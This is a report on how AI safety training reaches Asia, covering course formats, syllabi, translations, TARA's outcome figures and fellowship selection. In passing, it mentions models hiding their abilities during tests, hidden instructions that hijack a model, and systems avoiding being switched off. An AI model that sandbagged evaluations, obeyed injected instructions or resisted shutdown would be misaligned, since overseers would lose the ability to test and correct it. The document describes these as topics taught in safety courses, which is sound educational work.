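The argument starts from Japan's weak bargaining position, since no Asian country except China can match American salaries for AI researchers or American spending on computing. A talented researcher therefore needs another reason to move to Tokyo or stay there. A decent salary and cheap rent are not enough if nobody can explain what Japan is trying to do or where the job might lead. The engineer favours tools for checking and controlling the models that companies already use, and considers research into how models work internally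 too far from practical use.

The engineer compares Japan with Singapore and South Korea. Singapore concentrated on verification, the independent checking of AI systems. South Korea's AISI tests the country's own large models every six months, as part of a national competition to build them. Japan's institute was absent from the panels at recent international events. The engineer asks Koskinen to work out what Japan is uniquely placed to do before asking donors for money.

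The engineer knows both sides of this divide, as a researcher with Shiba AI Lab who has taught ARENA material to more than 20 students in Tokyo. The engineer's employer also has a contract with Japan's AISI and the Cabinet Office to build a testing environment for advanced models. The institute's money has therefore reached at least one member of the volunteer community through that contract.

This account fits the failed applications better than Koskinen's does. A funder reading proposals from several countries has little reason to choose one that could come from anywhere. Koskinen points to low costs, a culture that values caution and Japan's standing as a neutral party in international discussions. These are reasons to pay people who live in Japan, but a donor still would not know what 35 researchers would study. Koskinen prefers to spread money across several kinds of work, and would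 cut the plan's two research grants first if money ran short.

The Singapore example supports the engineer's argument only weakly. SASH's $336,000 award for general support dates from 2025, and the verification prototype that the engineer praises came in 2026. The government had already published research priorities before the award, but the hub appears to have received substantial funding before it had much verification work to show. The engineer also notes that FAR.AI opened its Singapore office in the same month that the country issued updated priorities, but allows that this may be a coincidence. Because the two events were so close together, the office was almost certainly planned before the update came out.

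Japan also has something of a strategy. In its plans, the government repeatedly favours robots, AI agents and international standards, a recognisable niche for a country with a large robotics industry. But this niche is not connected to the people who attend study groups in Tokyo. The engineer mostly criticises the institute, METI and the Cabinet Office, and volunteers cannot set policy for any of them.

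Koskinen better explains why people who already know what they want to study still leave. Someone whose savings run out after six months cannot wait for a national plan. The engineer does not explain who would write that plan while nearly everyone in the community has another job. A sensible first grant might pay one or two people for a year to develop a research programme with the groups and the national laboratories. At Koskinen's rates, this would cost $60,000 to $120,000, and donors could judge the result before paying for 40 more posts.

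In August, the engineer was drafting a basic strategy and inviting comments. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement of a finished strategy or of a large grant to the regranting body. The next indication may come from Astralis Foundation's call for work in middle powers. Applicants should hear back by 18 December if the foundation keeps to its timetable.

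## Introductory courses and translated reading

A group with no grant can still teach, because BlueDot's introductory courses are free and anyone may reuse the material. Volunteers in Japan and India already teach this way. Much of their material comes from Europe, and they often teach in English.

### How the course works

The format dates from summer 2021, when EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group, ran an online seminar programme for 168 participants. Most of them, and most of the 28 facilitators, lived outside Britain. Each week for seven weeks, groups of about five read for two hours and then talked with a facilitator for an hour and a half. The same team set up BlueDot Impact the following year. By early 2023 the course had eight weeks of reading and discussion, followed by a four-week project, according to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*.

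Most newcomers now begin with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course taken over five days or five weeks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Like BlueDot's technical course, the course combines reading, writing and small-group discussion on Zoom. Participants meet the same people each time, which gives them a reason to finish the reading. BlueDot now offers a separate "project sprint" for people who want to produce something of their own.

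BlueDot Impact taught 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and its total passed 10,000 in 2026, according to its *About us* page. It has raised $71 million. In 2026 BlueDot, AI safety's main provider of introductory courses, moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco, where the field's largest funder is also based.

BlueDot does not appear to publish participant numbers by country. The closest substitute is *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024), a staff member's analysis of one round of its alignment course. It compares "strong" participants, who had a top-rated application, a high-quality project or a facilitator's recommendation, with the rest. Participants from countries with a GDP per person of $20,000 or less made up 6 per cent of the strong group and 19 per cent of the others. India is far below that threshold, while Japan,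 South Korea and Singapore are above it.

Jones suggests that people in richer countries may have had better schooling, more free time and money for a project, or more reliable internet connections. Projects were also marked partly on clear writing, which may have hurt people writing in a second language, though that would affect participants in Tokyo at least as much as those in Delhi. Jones decided not to use country when selecting participants, partly because doing so seemed unfair.

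Undergraduates attended 5.9 sessions on average, compared with 7.6 for working professionals, and asked to switch groups unusually often. Jones planned to keep giving them low priority. Indian groups recruit largely at universities, so they teach many of the people BlueDot is least keen to accept.

### How a local group uses the curriculum

A student society or a group of colleagues can teach a BlueDot course without asking permission. Under BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026), they may change the readings and exercises if they credit BlueDot and give the course a name of their own. They may not issue BlueDot certificates. BlueDot supplies discussion documents, training material for facilitators and open-source software, but it does not host the software or train anyone in person.

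The local organisers recruit participants, lead the discussions and find a room. BlueDot will consider paying for a venue, snacks or a stipend if the organisers have a talented group and can explain what the course will achieve.

Around the start of 2024, BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups worldwide were using its curricula, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*. BlueDot did not plan to give them much more help. Jones explained that it had tried working closely with a few groups, and that involving a third party could add more work than it saved, especially on small courses.

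BlueDot Impact asks organisers to report how many people finished and whether any stood out, so that it can connect promising people with opportunities. This could be very useful to a student in Agartala who knows nobody in the field. It also means a volunteer course in India can find recruits for employers abroad. BlueDot's course page lists 25 organisations where its alumni work, including Anthropic, the European Commission and NATO. None is headquartered in Asia, although BlueDot presumably chose the names most likely to impress applicants.

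There is little evidence of local cohorts outside India. Koskinen reports that Japan's part-time volunteers facilitate BlueDot courses, among other things, but gives no numbers. BlueDot Impact invited its alumni to the meet-up it held with SASH in Singapore, so it evidently had some there. The best-documented introductory material in South Korea is a government translation of an international report.

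### Courses in India

The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, one of the country's most selective universities, had an early local version. AISCF IIT Delhi's *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* (2023) advertised eight weeks of reading groups starting that August. Despite its name, it was an introductory course for the university's students and required no previous knowledge. BlueDot advised the organisers and hosted their web page.

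The organisers planned to take 24 to 30 students and divide them into three groups: those with research experience in machine learning, those who knew the basics, and those with little or no knowledge of AI. Each group would meet on campus, with breaks for exams. The organisers promised printed readings that would take three or four hours a week, as well as hackathons, dinners and online lectures by researchers from universities such as Berkeley and Stanford. They did not name a funder.

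The start date moved from 16 to 19 August, according to AISCF IIT Delhi's *AISCF AI Safety Careers Fellowship IIT Delhi* (2023). The organisers accepted late applications but did not promise to read them. There appear to be no public figures on how many students applied or finished, or on what they did next.

A nationwide course followed in 2024. Axiom Futures' *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* (2024) invited students and young professionals, including Indians living abroad, to eight to ten weeks of online modules and seminars, with a project for some participants. The Indian course and the Singapore hub relied on the same intermediary, Impact Academy, a charity that had helped set up Axiom Futures and later received SASH's grant.

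AI Safety India planned a free online course for summer 2025, *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1 Program)* (2025), open to people from any country. Participants would work in groups of five to ten, with eight weeks of study and a two-week project. At six to ten hours a week, the course would take at least 60 hours, more than twice as long as AGI Strategy.

The organisers thought existing introductory courses taught too much theory and too little practice, so they adapted their syllabus from the Atlas, an online textbook written in France, and added coding exercises and small projects. AI Safety India recruited through two Indian universities and effective altruism groups. Its facilitators had mostly learned the subject on foreign courses, including BlueDot's. Raj, the founder, had also taken a Hungarian programme and taught for AI Safety Collab, a European scheme in which local groups share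 facilitators.

AI Safety India asked for money on Manifund, a website for public funding proposals, and raised nothing. Its budget shows that an introductory course costs little when nobody is paid.

| Item | Minimum budget | Target budget |
|---|---|---|
| Video calls, transcription and chat software | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Advertising | $100 | $100 |
| Facilitators | Volunteers | $9,000 |
| Director, advisers and two other leads | Volunteers | $16,000 |
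| Contingency (10 per cent) | $610 | $3,110 |
| Total | $6,710 | $34,210 |

With the organisers' goal of 100 participants, the minimum works out to $67 per person and the target to $342. Even the minimum looks generous in places, since it includes $3,000 for two competing video-call services. A single BlueDot grant for small projects, worth up to $20,000, could have covered the minimum almost three times over. The organisers said they were already overloaded, and listed this and a shortage of paid facilitators among the most likely causes of failure.

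AI Safety India planned to follow the course with an in-person research fellowship in India, similar to MATS and ARENA, and then with help writing and submitting papers. These later phases are the part of the plan most relevant to whether imported courses can start a local field, because they would have let graduates continue in AI safety without leaving the country. AI Safety India does not appear to have published how many people applied or finished, or any results from the later phases.

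Indian academics also teach the subject themselves. *Safe AI*, a list of activities from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, includes a course on responsible and safe AI with IIIT Hyderabad and a summer school with ACM India, a computing society. The centre also has a research project on whether language models are ready for use in Indian law.

### An imported syllabus and a Japanese one

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week graduate elective that local academics designed at a private science and engineering university in Japan, evidently the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo. Before designing it, they compared courses at Stanford, Princeton and other universities with BlueDot's. They found that Japanese courses mostly covered ethics and general knowledge of AI, and rarely asked students to work out how a system might fail and how to test it.

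IIT Delhi's organisers called their syllabus a "curated version" of BlueDot's.

| Week | IIT Delhi, 2023 | Shibaura, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Basics of machine learning |
| 2 | Reward misspecification; instrumental convergence | Neural networks and simple generative models |
| 3 | Goal misgeneralisation | How a language model is built; overview of alignment |
| 4 | Scalable oversight by splitting up tasks | Midterm presentations; talk on agent foundations and corrigibility |
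| 5 | Scalable oversight by adversarial methods | Outer and inner alignment; discussion of ways to steer a model |
| 6 | Interpretability | Testing tools, governance and AGI; talk on agent safety |
| 7 | Agent foundations or governance; careers | Final presentations and report |

The Delhi course began with the prospect of very powerful AI and then covered ways people could lose control of it. Reward misspecification means rewarding a system for something slightly different from what its designers want. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns a goal that only happens to match it during training. Instrumental convergence is the argument that systems with very different goals would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Weeks 4 and 5 covered scalable oversight, or how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. One approach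 splits a hard task into pieces that a person can check, and another has AI systems look for each other's mistakes.

The Shibaura students spent their first two weeks on how the technology works. Their teachers also gave more attention to the failures of existing products, such as false answers, leaks of private data and hidden instructions that hijack a model. Students did no programming. For the final project, each team chose a risk, identified who it might harm, and planned a test and a remedy. The Delhi course ended with a session on careers in alignment.

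Even so, the Japanese syllabus includes many imported ideas, such as outer alignment, inner alignment and corrigibility. Outer alignment is roughly the problem of setting the right goal, and inner alignment is roughly the problem of getting the system to adopt it. Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley did much of the early work on it. Neither weekly plan names a national law, and neither gives a week to jobs, although unemployment was the main moral concern about AI for 58 per cent of Japanese students in a 2021 survey that Tan and colleagues reproduce.

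The examples in BlueDot Impact's newer technical course are no more local. In its unit on dangerous capabilities, participants choose whether to study safety testing at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. These are sensible choices because the companies have built some of the most capable models. But a Korean participant would learn nothing there about how Naver tests its models, and an Indian participant would find no Indian example.

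Informal seminars in Tokyo cover local subjects more often. AI Safety Tokyo's *勉強会しませんか*, an invitation to its study group, lists 30 past sessions. Four were about Japanese law or business, including the AI Promotion Act and copyright rules, and a fifth presented research from Japan. Most of the others discussed foreign work, such as Anthropic's papers on Claude, the American scenario *AI 2027* and a draft US law.

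The Shibaura course has published results, which is rare. Of the 35 students enrolled, 19 answered an anonymous survey at the end. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and 16 were satisfied overall. Nobody tested the students before and after the course, and those who did not answer the survey may have been less happy. A student project also led to a paper at an ICLR workshop, which is a good result for an introductory course. Students could earn university credit for the work without going abroad.

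### Translated books and reports

Some of the main books on AI risk are available in Japanese and Korean. Commercial publishers released both books below, so no AI safety group had to raise money for them. Government institutes translated the two official documents.

| Original | Translation | Publisher of the translation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Japanese and Korean, 2017 | Nikkei; Kachi | About three years |
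| Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible* (2019) | Japanese and Korean, 2021 | Misuzu Shobo; Gimm-Young | About two years |
| US standards institute NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) | Japanese, 2024 | Japan's AISI | More than a year |
| *International AI Safety Report 2025* | Korean, 2026 | Korea AISI | 13 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is the closest thing the field has to an official textbook. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group of 100 experts who wrote it, and the British government published it on 29 January 2025. Within three weeks, Britain added summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, which together with English are the six official languages of the United Nations. This selection left out Japanese, Korean and every Indian language.

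Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) announced an official Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report on 4 March 2026. The institute's experts translated it, so the Korean state paid at least the staff costs. They also added examples of Korean laws, institutions and technology from members of the institute's research consortium. No Western charity seems to have been involved. The Korean edition is more local than either the Delhi or the Tokyo syllabus.

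The Korean version was also late, appearing after the 2026 edition of the report was already out in English. Korean officials had been considering a translation since about mid-2025, when slides by Korea AISI mentioned a proposal to cooperate on one. The institute promised to translate the 2026 edition too, but gave no date. KDI, a Korean government think tank, and Britain's AISI organised a presentation of the new edition on 15 May, hosted by the British Embassy in Seoul, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

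Japan's AI Safety Institute lists a translation of the American risk management framework and its accompanying playbook among its achievements for 2024. These documents help organisations identify and manage problems in the AI systems they build or use, which suits an institute whose main audience is business.

Koskinen says volunteers in Japan also translate material, but does not list titles. BlueDot Impact allows people to adapt the material it wrote, but it does not own many of the articles and videos it links to. Anyone who wants to publish a whole course in Japanese might therefore have to ask each owner for permission.

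### Words for "safety" and "alignment"

Japan and South Korea have chosen different words for the name of the field. Japan AISI writes "AI safety" as AIセーフティ (*sēfuti*), using an English loanword, as in the Japanese title of its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*. Japanese has an everyday word for safety, 安全 (*anzen*), but the loanword marks the subject as a new specialism. The Korean institute uses 안전 (*anjeon*), the Korean form of that everyday word. Korean readers will understand it at once, but it also covers physical safety, such as on a building site.

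"Alignment" is harder to translate because the English word is already a metaphor in AI, where it means getting a system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Japanese writers usually borrow it as アライメント (*araimento*), which many drivers know from wheel alignment. Koreans often translate it as 정렬 (*jeongnyeol*), "lining up", which programmers also use for sorting a list. A newcomer can't tell from either term what the AI is supposed to line up with, so a teacher or translator has to explain it.

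Publishers have the same trouble with titles. The Japanese subtitle of Russell's *Human Compatible* conveys compatibility with 互換 (*gokan*), a word people use for interchangeable computer parts. The Korean title is a question about how to make artificial intelligence that coexists with humans. This is easier to grasp but loses some of Russell's point, since a machine could coexist with people without doing what they want.

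### Who needs a translation

Koskinen says that many Japanese decision-makers are willing to learn about the risks of AI but do not have enough material in Japanese. Koskinen bases this claim on conversations and experience, not on a survey of politicians. The claim is also too broad, because Japan's AISI publishes guides, an annual report and a fact sheet in Japanese, and Japanese bookshops have stocked Bostrom's and Russell's books for years.

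The claim is more convincing for short, recent material about losing control of advanced AI. Official Japanese documents focus on safe products and business use. A member of parliament is unlikely to read Bostrom's long book, and even a good 2017 translation does not cover the AI agents that companies sell now.

Technical researchers need translations much less. Shiba AI Lab's members present their work at international conferences, where the papers are in English. AI Safety Tokyo holds its study group in English and directs people who prefer to speak Japanese to the AI Alignment Network. A Japanese version of a BlueDot course would save some effort for a researcher who reads English papers every week, but it would rarely determine whether they enter the field.

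Participants can also use a language model on their own to turn each week's readings, even long reports, into readable Japanese or Korean within minutes. Machine translation would help less in a two-hour Zoom discussion, where someone who needs extra time to follow an argument may never get to speak. A discussion group in Japanese or Korean would therefore help beginners more than another translated reading list.

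Unlike a quick machine translation, the Korean edition gives officials consistent terms, local examples and the authority of a government institute, and they can cite it in a memo. Those advantages do not justify a 13-month wait. An institute could release a machine translation of the summary in the first week, clearly marked as a draft, and have its experts correct the terms and add local cases afterwards.

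## Technical training in Asian cities with the ARENA curriculum

ARENA teaches people to build tests for language models, mostly by having them write code. Graduates of introductory courses can explain why a model might hide its abilities during such a test, but usually cannot build one. TARA has used the ARENA curriculum since 2025, first in Australia and then in Asia.

### What ARENA teaches

In its May and June 2026 round, ARENA spent a week on each of five subjects. The optional first week covered neural networks. Participants learned to use PyTorch, a common software library for building networks, and studied backpropagation, the method for adjusting a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors.

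The second week covered transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Participants built one from scratch and then practised mechanistic interpretability, working out which computations inside a model produce its answers. One exercise used linear probes, simple classifiers that show whether a model's internal activity contains particular information.

The third week was on reinforcement learning. Participants first trained agents in simple environments and then trained language models using human ratings, as AI companies do. In the fourth week they wrote evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They decided which threats mattered, used a model to generate test questions, and built AI agents to test. They also learned to use Inspect, a testing library from Britain's AI Security Institute. The last week was for projects and careers advice,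 with talks by people from MATS and Apollo Research.

Participants estimated that learning all this alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. One valued the course's structure and motivation more than the time saved, because without them they might never have learned the material.

ARENA received 571 applications for that round, and 26 people completed it. Across that round and those of spring 2025 and January 2026, ARENA selected 102 people, but 22 of them could not come. ARENA attributes this to personal circumstances without giving details. Many people with young children or an unsympathetic employer probably never applied, so the format must exclude more than these 22 people.

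ARENA tells applicants whether they have a place about six weeks before the course starts. That is little time to arrange a month's leave, and Indian citizens also have to get a British visa. Citizens of Japan, South Korea and Singapore can usually make short visits without one. ARENA lists India among its participants' countries in two of the three rounds, Singapore in one, and Japan and South Korea in none.

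### Fourteen Saturdays

TARA began as a project of AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, which Kyriacos directed at the time. He considered a residential course like ARENA but chose Saturday meetings, because he estimated that flights and housing would make a residential course five to ten times as expensive.

According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, a report on the 2025 pilot, each session ran from 9.30 a.m. to 5 p.m. and began with an hour's lecture. Participants then worked through ARENA's exercises by pair programming, in which one person writes code while the other checks it, and they swap regularly. They had a different partner each week. A teacher supported participants in both cities online. Outside the sessions, participants studied for nearly three and a half hours in a typical week.

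Each Saturday covered about one day of ARENA, so the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers cut it to 14.

| Subject | Days at ARENA, summer 2026 | Saturdays at TARA, 2025 | ARENA participants' confidence out of 10, before and after | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5 (optional) | 3 | 5.7 to 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 5 | 5 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 2.4 |
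| Reinforcement learning | 5 | None | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 3 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Project | 5 | 3 | Not rated | Not estimated |

The confidence scores are participants' own ratings, and nobody checked them with an exam. TARA's pilot left out reinforcement learning, which is the subject people most needed help with if the estimates of self-study time are right. Several participants asked for it, and TARA's description of the 2026 course includes it.

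People tend to drop out of free courses, so TARA asked each participant for a refundable bond of 150 Australian dollars (AUD). Anyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and finished a project got AUD 165 back. In 2026, people who could not afford the bond could ask for a waiver.

The project took up the last three weeks. Some participants added tests to a public collection built on Inspect. Others tried to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, or studied a small model trained on the board game Othello.

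### The Australian pilot

Kyriacos asked for $14,901.25 on Manifund, and Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, gave him the full amount. Kidd disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Kyriacos's organisation. He thought Australian talent was strong, partly because MATS had already taken about 12 Australians.

The pilot ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. TARA admitted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 completed the course. It selected participants from their written applications alone, whereas ARENA also uses a coding test and interviews. Some participants later felt that differences in skill within pairs had held them back, and the organisers said they would consider adding a test and interviews.

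The 90 per cent completion rate is impressive for a course that took up 14 Saturdays, and better than the 80 per cent Kyriacos had aimed for. Those who finished estimated, on average, that they would have had a 42 per cent chance of completing ARENA's material alone. The estimate is hypothetical, but it agrees with what ARENA's participants said about structure. It also suggests that free exercises help but are not enough for someone in Seoul with no group to join.

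The pilot cost AUD 18,880, or AUD 899 (a little under US$600) for each person admitted. Another participant would have added only AUD 382, if the same teacher could handle the larger group. Two companies or institutions lent rooms for free. TARA later noted that the organisers were volunteers or paid from other grants, and that the cost would otherwise be "much higher". It still expected a properly staffed version to be five to fifteen times cheaper than an in-person fellowship.

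TARA's pay for teachers gives some idea of the cost at a larger scale. In the second half of 2026, it offered AUD 80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or about AUD 14,560 over 14 weeks. If each teacher had 26 participants, as TARA planned for the first half of the year, teaching would cost about AUD 560 per person. Food, computing and staff to find rooms and recruit participants would add to that, but a place would probably still cost far less than one at ARENA, which has to house and feed people in London.

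### Tokyo, Singapore and the Indian cities

In 2026 TARA became a separate programme and expanded. Its first round of the year, from 7 March to 13 June, was planned for seven cities. Shortly before it began, Kyriacos reported that about 75 people had places in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. Taipei, the seventh city, had dropped out, and nine places were still open. TARA does not appear to have published numbers for each city, but an even split would mean about 25 people in Tokyo and Singapore together.

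The Tokyo course seems to have gone ahead, since Koskinen's August survey counts its teaching assistants. There is less evidence for Singapore beyond the announcement that places were available.

There are also no separate results for the Asian groups. By July, TARA was advertising that 95 per cent of participants were very or extremely satisfied with its management. Everyone who completed the Australian pilot had been satisfied, so the newer figure probably includes people who took the course in early 2026. If so, it combines participants in Tokyo and Singapore with those in Manila and three Australian cities.

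For the second round, TARA listed 12 possible cities, including Tokyo, Singapore, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad, but none in South Korea. The final choice depended on how many strong applicants each city had. In early August the organisers were still looking for teachers, including people who could work in the Indian time zone. As of early December, there appears to be no public list of the cities where the course opened. A 14-week course that started after that search would have finished in mid-November at the earliest, so any Indian graduates have had almost no time to find work.

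People in a city without a TARA group can still set up their own course. ARENA moved its material to a free learning site in early 2026, partly to help outside programmes. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes an earlier Finnish version for people who live far apart. Twelve participants studied ARENA's material remotely for five weeks, then met for a week of research. The organisers found it stressful because they had planned too little. The format might still suit Korea, where a few interested engineers in Seoul and Daejeon could work online and meet only at the end.

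### The claim that 60 per cent found a place

TARA advertises that 60 per cent of surveyed 2025 graduates, or nine of the 15 it tracked, got a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. All 15 presumably came from the pilot, its only course in 2025.

Four of the 19 people who completed the pilot are therefore missing from the survey. If none of them found anything, the success rate was 47 per cent of the 19, or 43 per cent of the 21 admitted. If all four did, it was 68 per cent of the 19. The lower figures are probably nearer the truth, since people with good news are more likely to answer a survey. The sample is also too small to predict much. Even if the 15 respondents were a random sample of everyone TARA might train, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 84 per cent.

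TARA has been careless with other figures from the pilot. Its original report says that 15 of 19 people (79 per cent) became more motivated to work in AI safety, but its advertisement for the next round gives 89 per cent. The advertisement also says that 94 per cent of participants would recommend the course. This looks like the average recommendation score, 9.43 out of 10, presented as a percentage of people.

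The category "fellowship or AI safety role" is broad. At six months, TARA reported that 29 per cent had gone on to competitive fellowships, and gave SPAR as an example. In SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants work remotely for as little as five hours a week over three months. Another 29 per cent had moved into AI safety roles, though the two groups may overlap. Three of the first roles graduates found were part-time. Broeren, who took the pilot course, later joined SPAR and now manages TARA's technical programme, a job in the field that consists of training more people.

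Kyriacos originally aimed for more than half of participants to move into AI safety *roles* within 12 months. The nine successes include fellowships, so they do not show whether TARA met this goal.

It is even harder to know how much TARA helped. Half of those admitted might have found something anyway, since they were motivated enough to give up 14 Saturdays. Job counts can be misleading. ARENA reported that six people left its summer 2026 course with full-time AI safety jobs to go to, but that all six had received their offers before the course began. TARA's figure does not separate posts that people found because of the course from those they would have found anyway.

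TARA could learn more with little extra effort by following up the applicants it rejects, of whom there were 25 in the pilot. Those who narrowly missed a place would make a useful comparison group, though the weakest applicants would not. If a city has more good applicants than places, TARA could also choose among the borderline cases by lottery and, a year later, compare those who got a place with those who didn't.

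For Asia, the biggest gap in the figure is that TARA does not say where the nine people work. Some may have moved to London and others may have stayed in Melbourne. Kidd decided to fund the pilot partly because Australians can get British and American work visas fairly easily and move to London or the Bay Area. The American visa he had in mind, the E-3, is only for Australians. Graduates in Tokyo or Delhi would face more paperwork and would often find interviews in English harder. They may find fewer posts than the Australians did, though more of those who succeed may stay in their own countries.

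### The Singapore course that apparently never ran

Singapore nearly had its own course before TARA arrived. In spring 2025 Jonathan Ng, who had been through both ARENA and MATS, asked for $15,303.82 to teach 12 people full-time from 2 to 27 June, according to Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)*. A research engineer at Singapore's AISI was to oversee the curriculum, which covered transformers, interpretability and evaluations, and SASH was to provide the venue.

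The request works out to $1,275 per person, about twice what Kyriacos had budgeted for TARA, and would cover 20 days of teaching compared with TARA's 13 or 14. It included no pay for organisers and no stipends, though Ng recognised that people might drop out without stipends. Ng wanted participants who were more junior and more local than ARENA's, especially students at Singapore's two largest universities during their summer break.

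Kidd read the proposal and noticed that parts of it, including performance targets, came straight from TARA's application. Ng apologised, credited TARA and, at Kyriacos's suggestion, renamed the course the Research Engineering Camp for Alignment Practitioners (RECAP). Organisers who need money from the same small group of donors have a strong incentive to copy an application that worked. The Singaporean course therefore had some of the same stated aims as TARA, an Australian course.

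Another commenter, Chris Leong, worried that a free programming course would attract people with no interest in safety. Leong suggested that Singapore might do better with a course that combined technical training and outreach, such as ML4Good.

There is no public sign that anyone funded Ng's course or that it took place. An early copy of the Manifund page, from April 2025, shows no offers of money. Ng's profile on the site shows a balance of zero and no news of the course. The zero balance is not proof, since Ng could have received the money and spent it, but a course that trained 12 people would normally leave some trace.

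Singapore's AISI had also given Ng about 30,000 Singapore dollars (roughly US$23,000) to organise programmes for students at the two universities. The grant was larger than Ng's request on Manifund, and it came from the kind of government body that Japanese volunteers have found hard to approach.

An ML4Good course took place in the city that September. One participant's *Experience Report* describes 14 people from Singapore, Japan, China, Taiwan, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. Valerie Pang of SASH was the main coordinator. The participant had been unsure about going into AI safety but left ready to spend more time on it.

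### Can a feeder course serve local research?

TARA's founders designed it to prepare participants for programmes elsewhere, specifically MATS and LASR, a London research programme. After the pilot, they wished they had guided its graduates towards these programmes more firmly. ARENA likewise advertises alumni who became MATS fellows or joined Apollo Research and Britain's AISI. A young engineer in Bangalore who takes either course will learn to see success as getting into one of these programmes or organisations.

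But TARA hopes to eventually train more than 1,000 people a year, far more than MATS can take. By TARA's count, MATS had accepted about 450 people in three and a half years, or around 130 a year. Even if MATS grew several times over and accepted only TARA graduates, most of them would have to find something else to do. If TARA expands without more jobs at home, most of its graduates will be turned down for the positions they apply for.

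Its founders also had local aims. Kyriacos expected Australia to open an AISI and wanted trained people ready to staff it. Ng hoped to place graduates at Singapore's. The evaluation exercises suit this work because someone who learns to test American models with Inspect can also test Korean ones, and the three Asian institutes all need people who can do this. Saturday courses also help a local community, since participants keep their jobs and get to know a dozen or so people in the same city.

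The balance of the syllabus is less suitable. The pilot spent five Saturdays on interpretability and three on evaluations. The Tokyo engineer who wants Japan to specialise in checking and controlling models that companies already use would need more time on evaluations than on interpretability. One ARENA participant in 2026 also asked whether interpretability still deserved so much time. But ARENA's participants found evaluations the easiest subject to learn alone, and only one of 26 chose it as their favourite, so a few extra Saturdays on it might add less than local organisers would expect.

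The project is a better place to bring in local questions. None of the pilot projects that TARA describes had a particular connection with Australia, which is unsurprising because beginners have three weeks and take their ideas from the exercises. TARA has considered giving future participants a list of ready-made projects. In Singapore, the government institute could write some of them. A hospital in Delhi might want to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Hindi than in English, and three people could start on that in three weeks.

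Someone local would have to supervise such work. A remote teacher with 26 participants has about 17 minutes for each on a Saturday, even without a lecture, and may know nothing about Indian hospitals. Paying a local researcher for one day a week during the project phase would cost little compared with sending one graduate to London. It would also give graduates someone to keep working with in June, when the course is over and the next programme to apply for is abroad.

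## Fellowships in the Bay Area and London and where their Asian alumni go

Graduates of technical courses who want to do original research often apply next to MATS. MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, 70 per cent more than for the previous round, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. It made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants.

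### How selection and mentoring work

In that round, MATS used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then used a model to mark the remaining applications against a scoring guide. On the track for experimental research, research skills counted for 50 per cent of the score, technical ability for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. MATS cut the research score by 15 per cent for experience in a neighbouring field and by 40 per cent for experience in a distant one, so an applicant from a distant field could score at most 80 out of 100. An engineer in Bangalore who had studied crop disease might lose points that a Berkeley student who had already worked on interpretability would keep.

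The top 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors. Mentors rank the applicants they want, applicants rank the mentors, and MATS uses both lists to make each successful applicant one offer.

For the winter 2027 round, MATS asked applicants for two written answers of up to 600 words and a 20-minute reasoning test, followed by a coding test of three to five hours for those who wanted to run experiments. Applicants can do all of this from home. Rejected applicants can apply again, and MATS says it routinely accepts candidates who have tried many times.

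Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. They usually submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at the end.

MATS held its first autumn round in 2026, as part of a move to three rounds a year. The round lasted ten weeks and ended on 4 December. The next is two weeks longer and pays 28 per cent more per month. Two other programmes have quite different entry rules. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers four months of research with mentors from the company. GovAI, a research institute in London, offers three months of work on AI policy, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

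| Programme | Length and place | Pay | Computing budget | Permission to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks in Berkeley or London | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,000 a month | J-1 visa support for Berkeley |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks in Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work | J-1 visa support for Berkeley, none for London |
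| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | Four months in Berkeley or London, or remotely within the US, UK or Canada | $3,850 a week in the US | About $15,000 a month | Fellows must already have it |
| GovAI, winter 2027 | 12 weeks in London | £12,000 in total, plus travel support and weekday lunches | None listed | Three-month work visa available |

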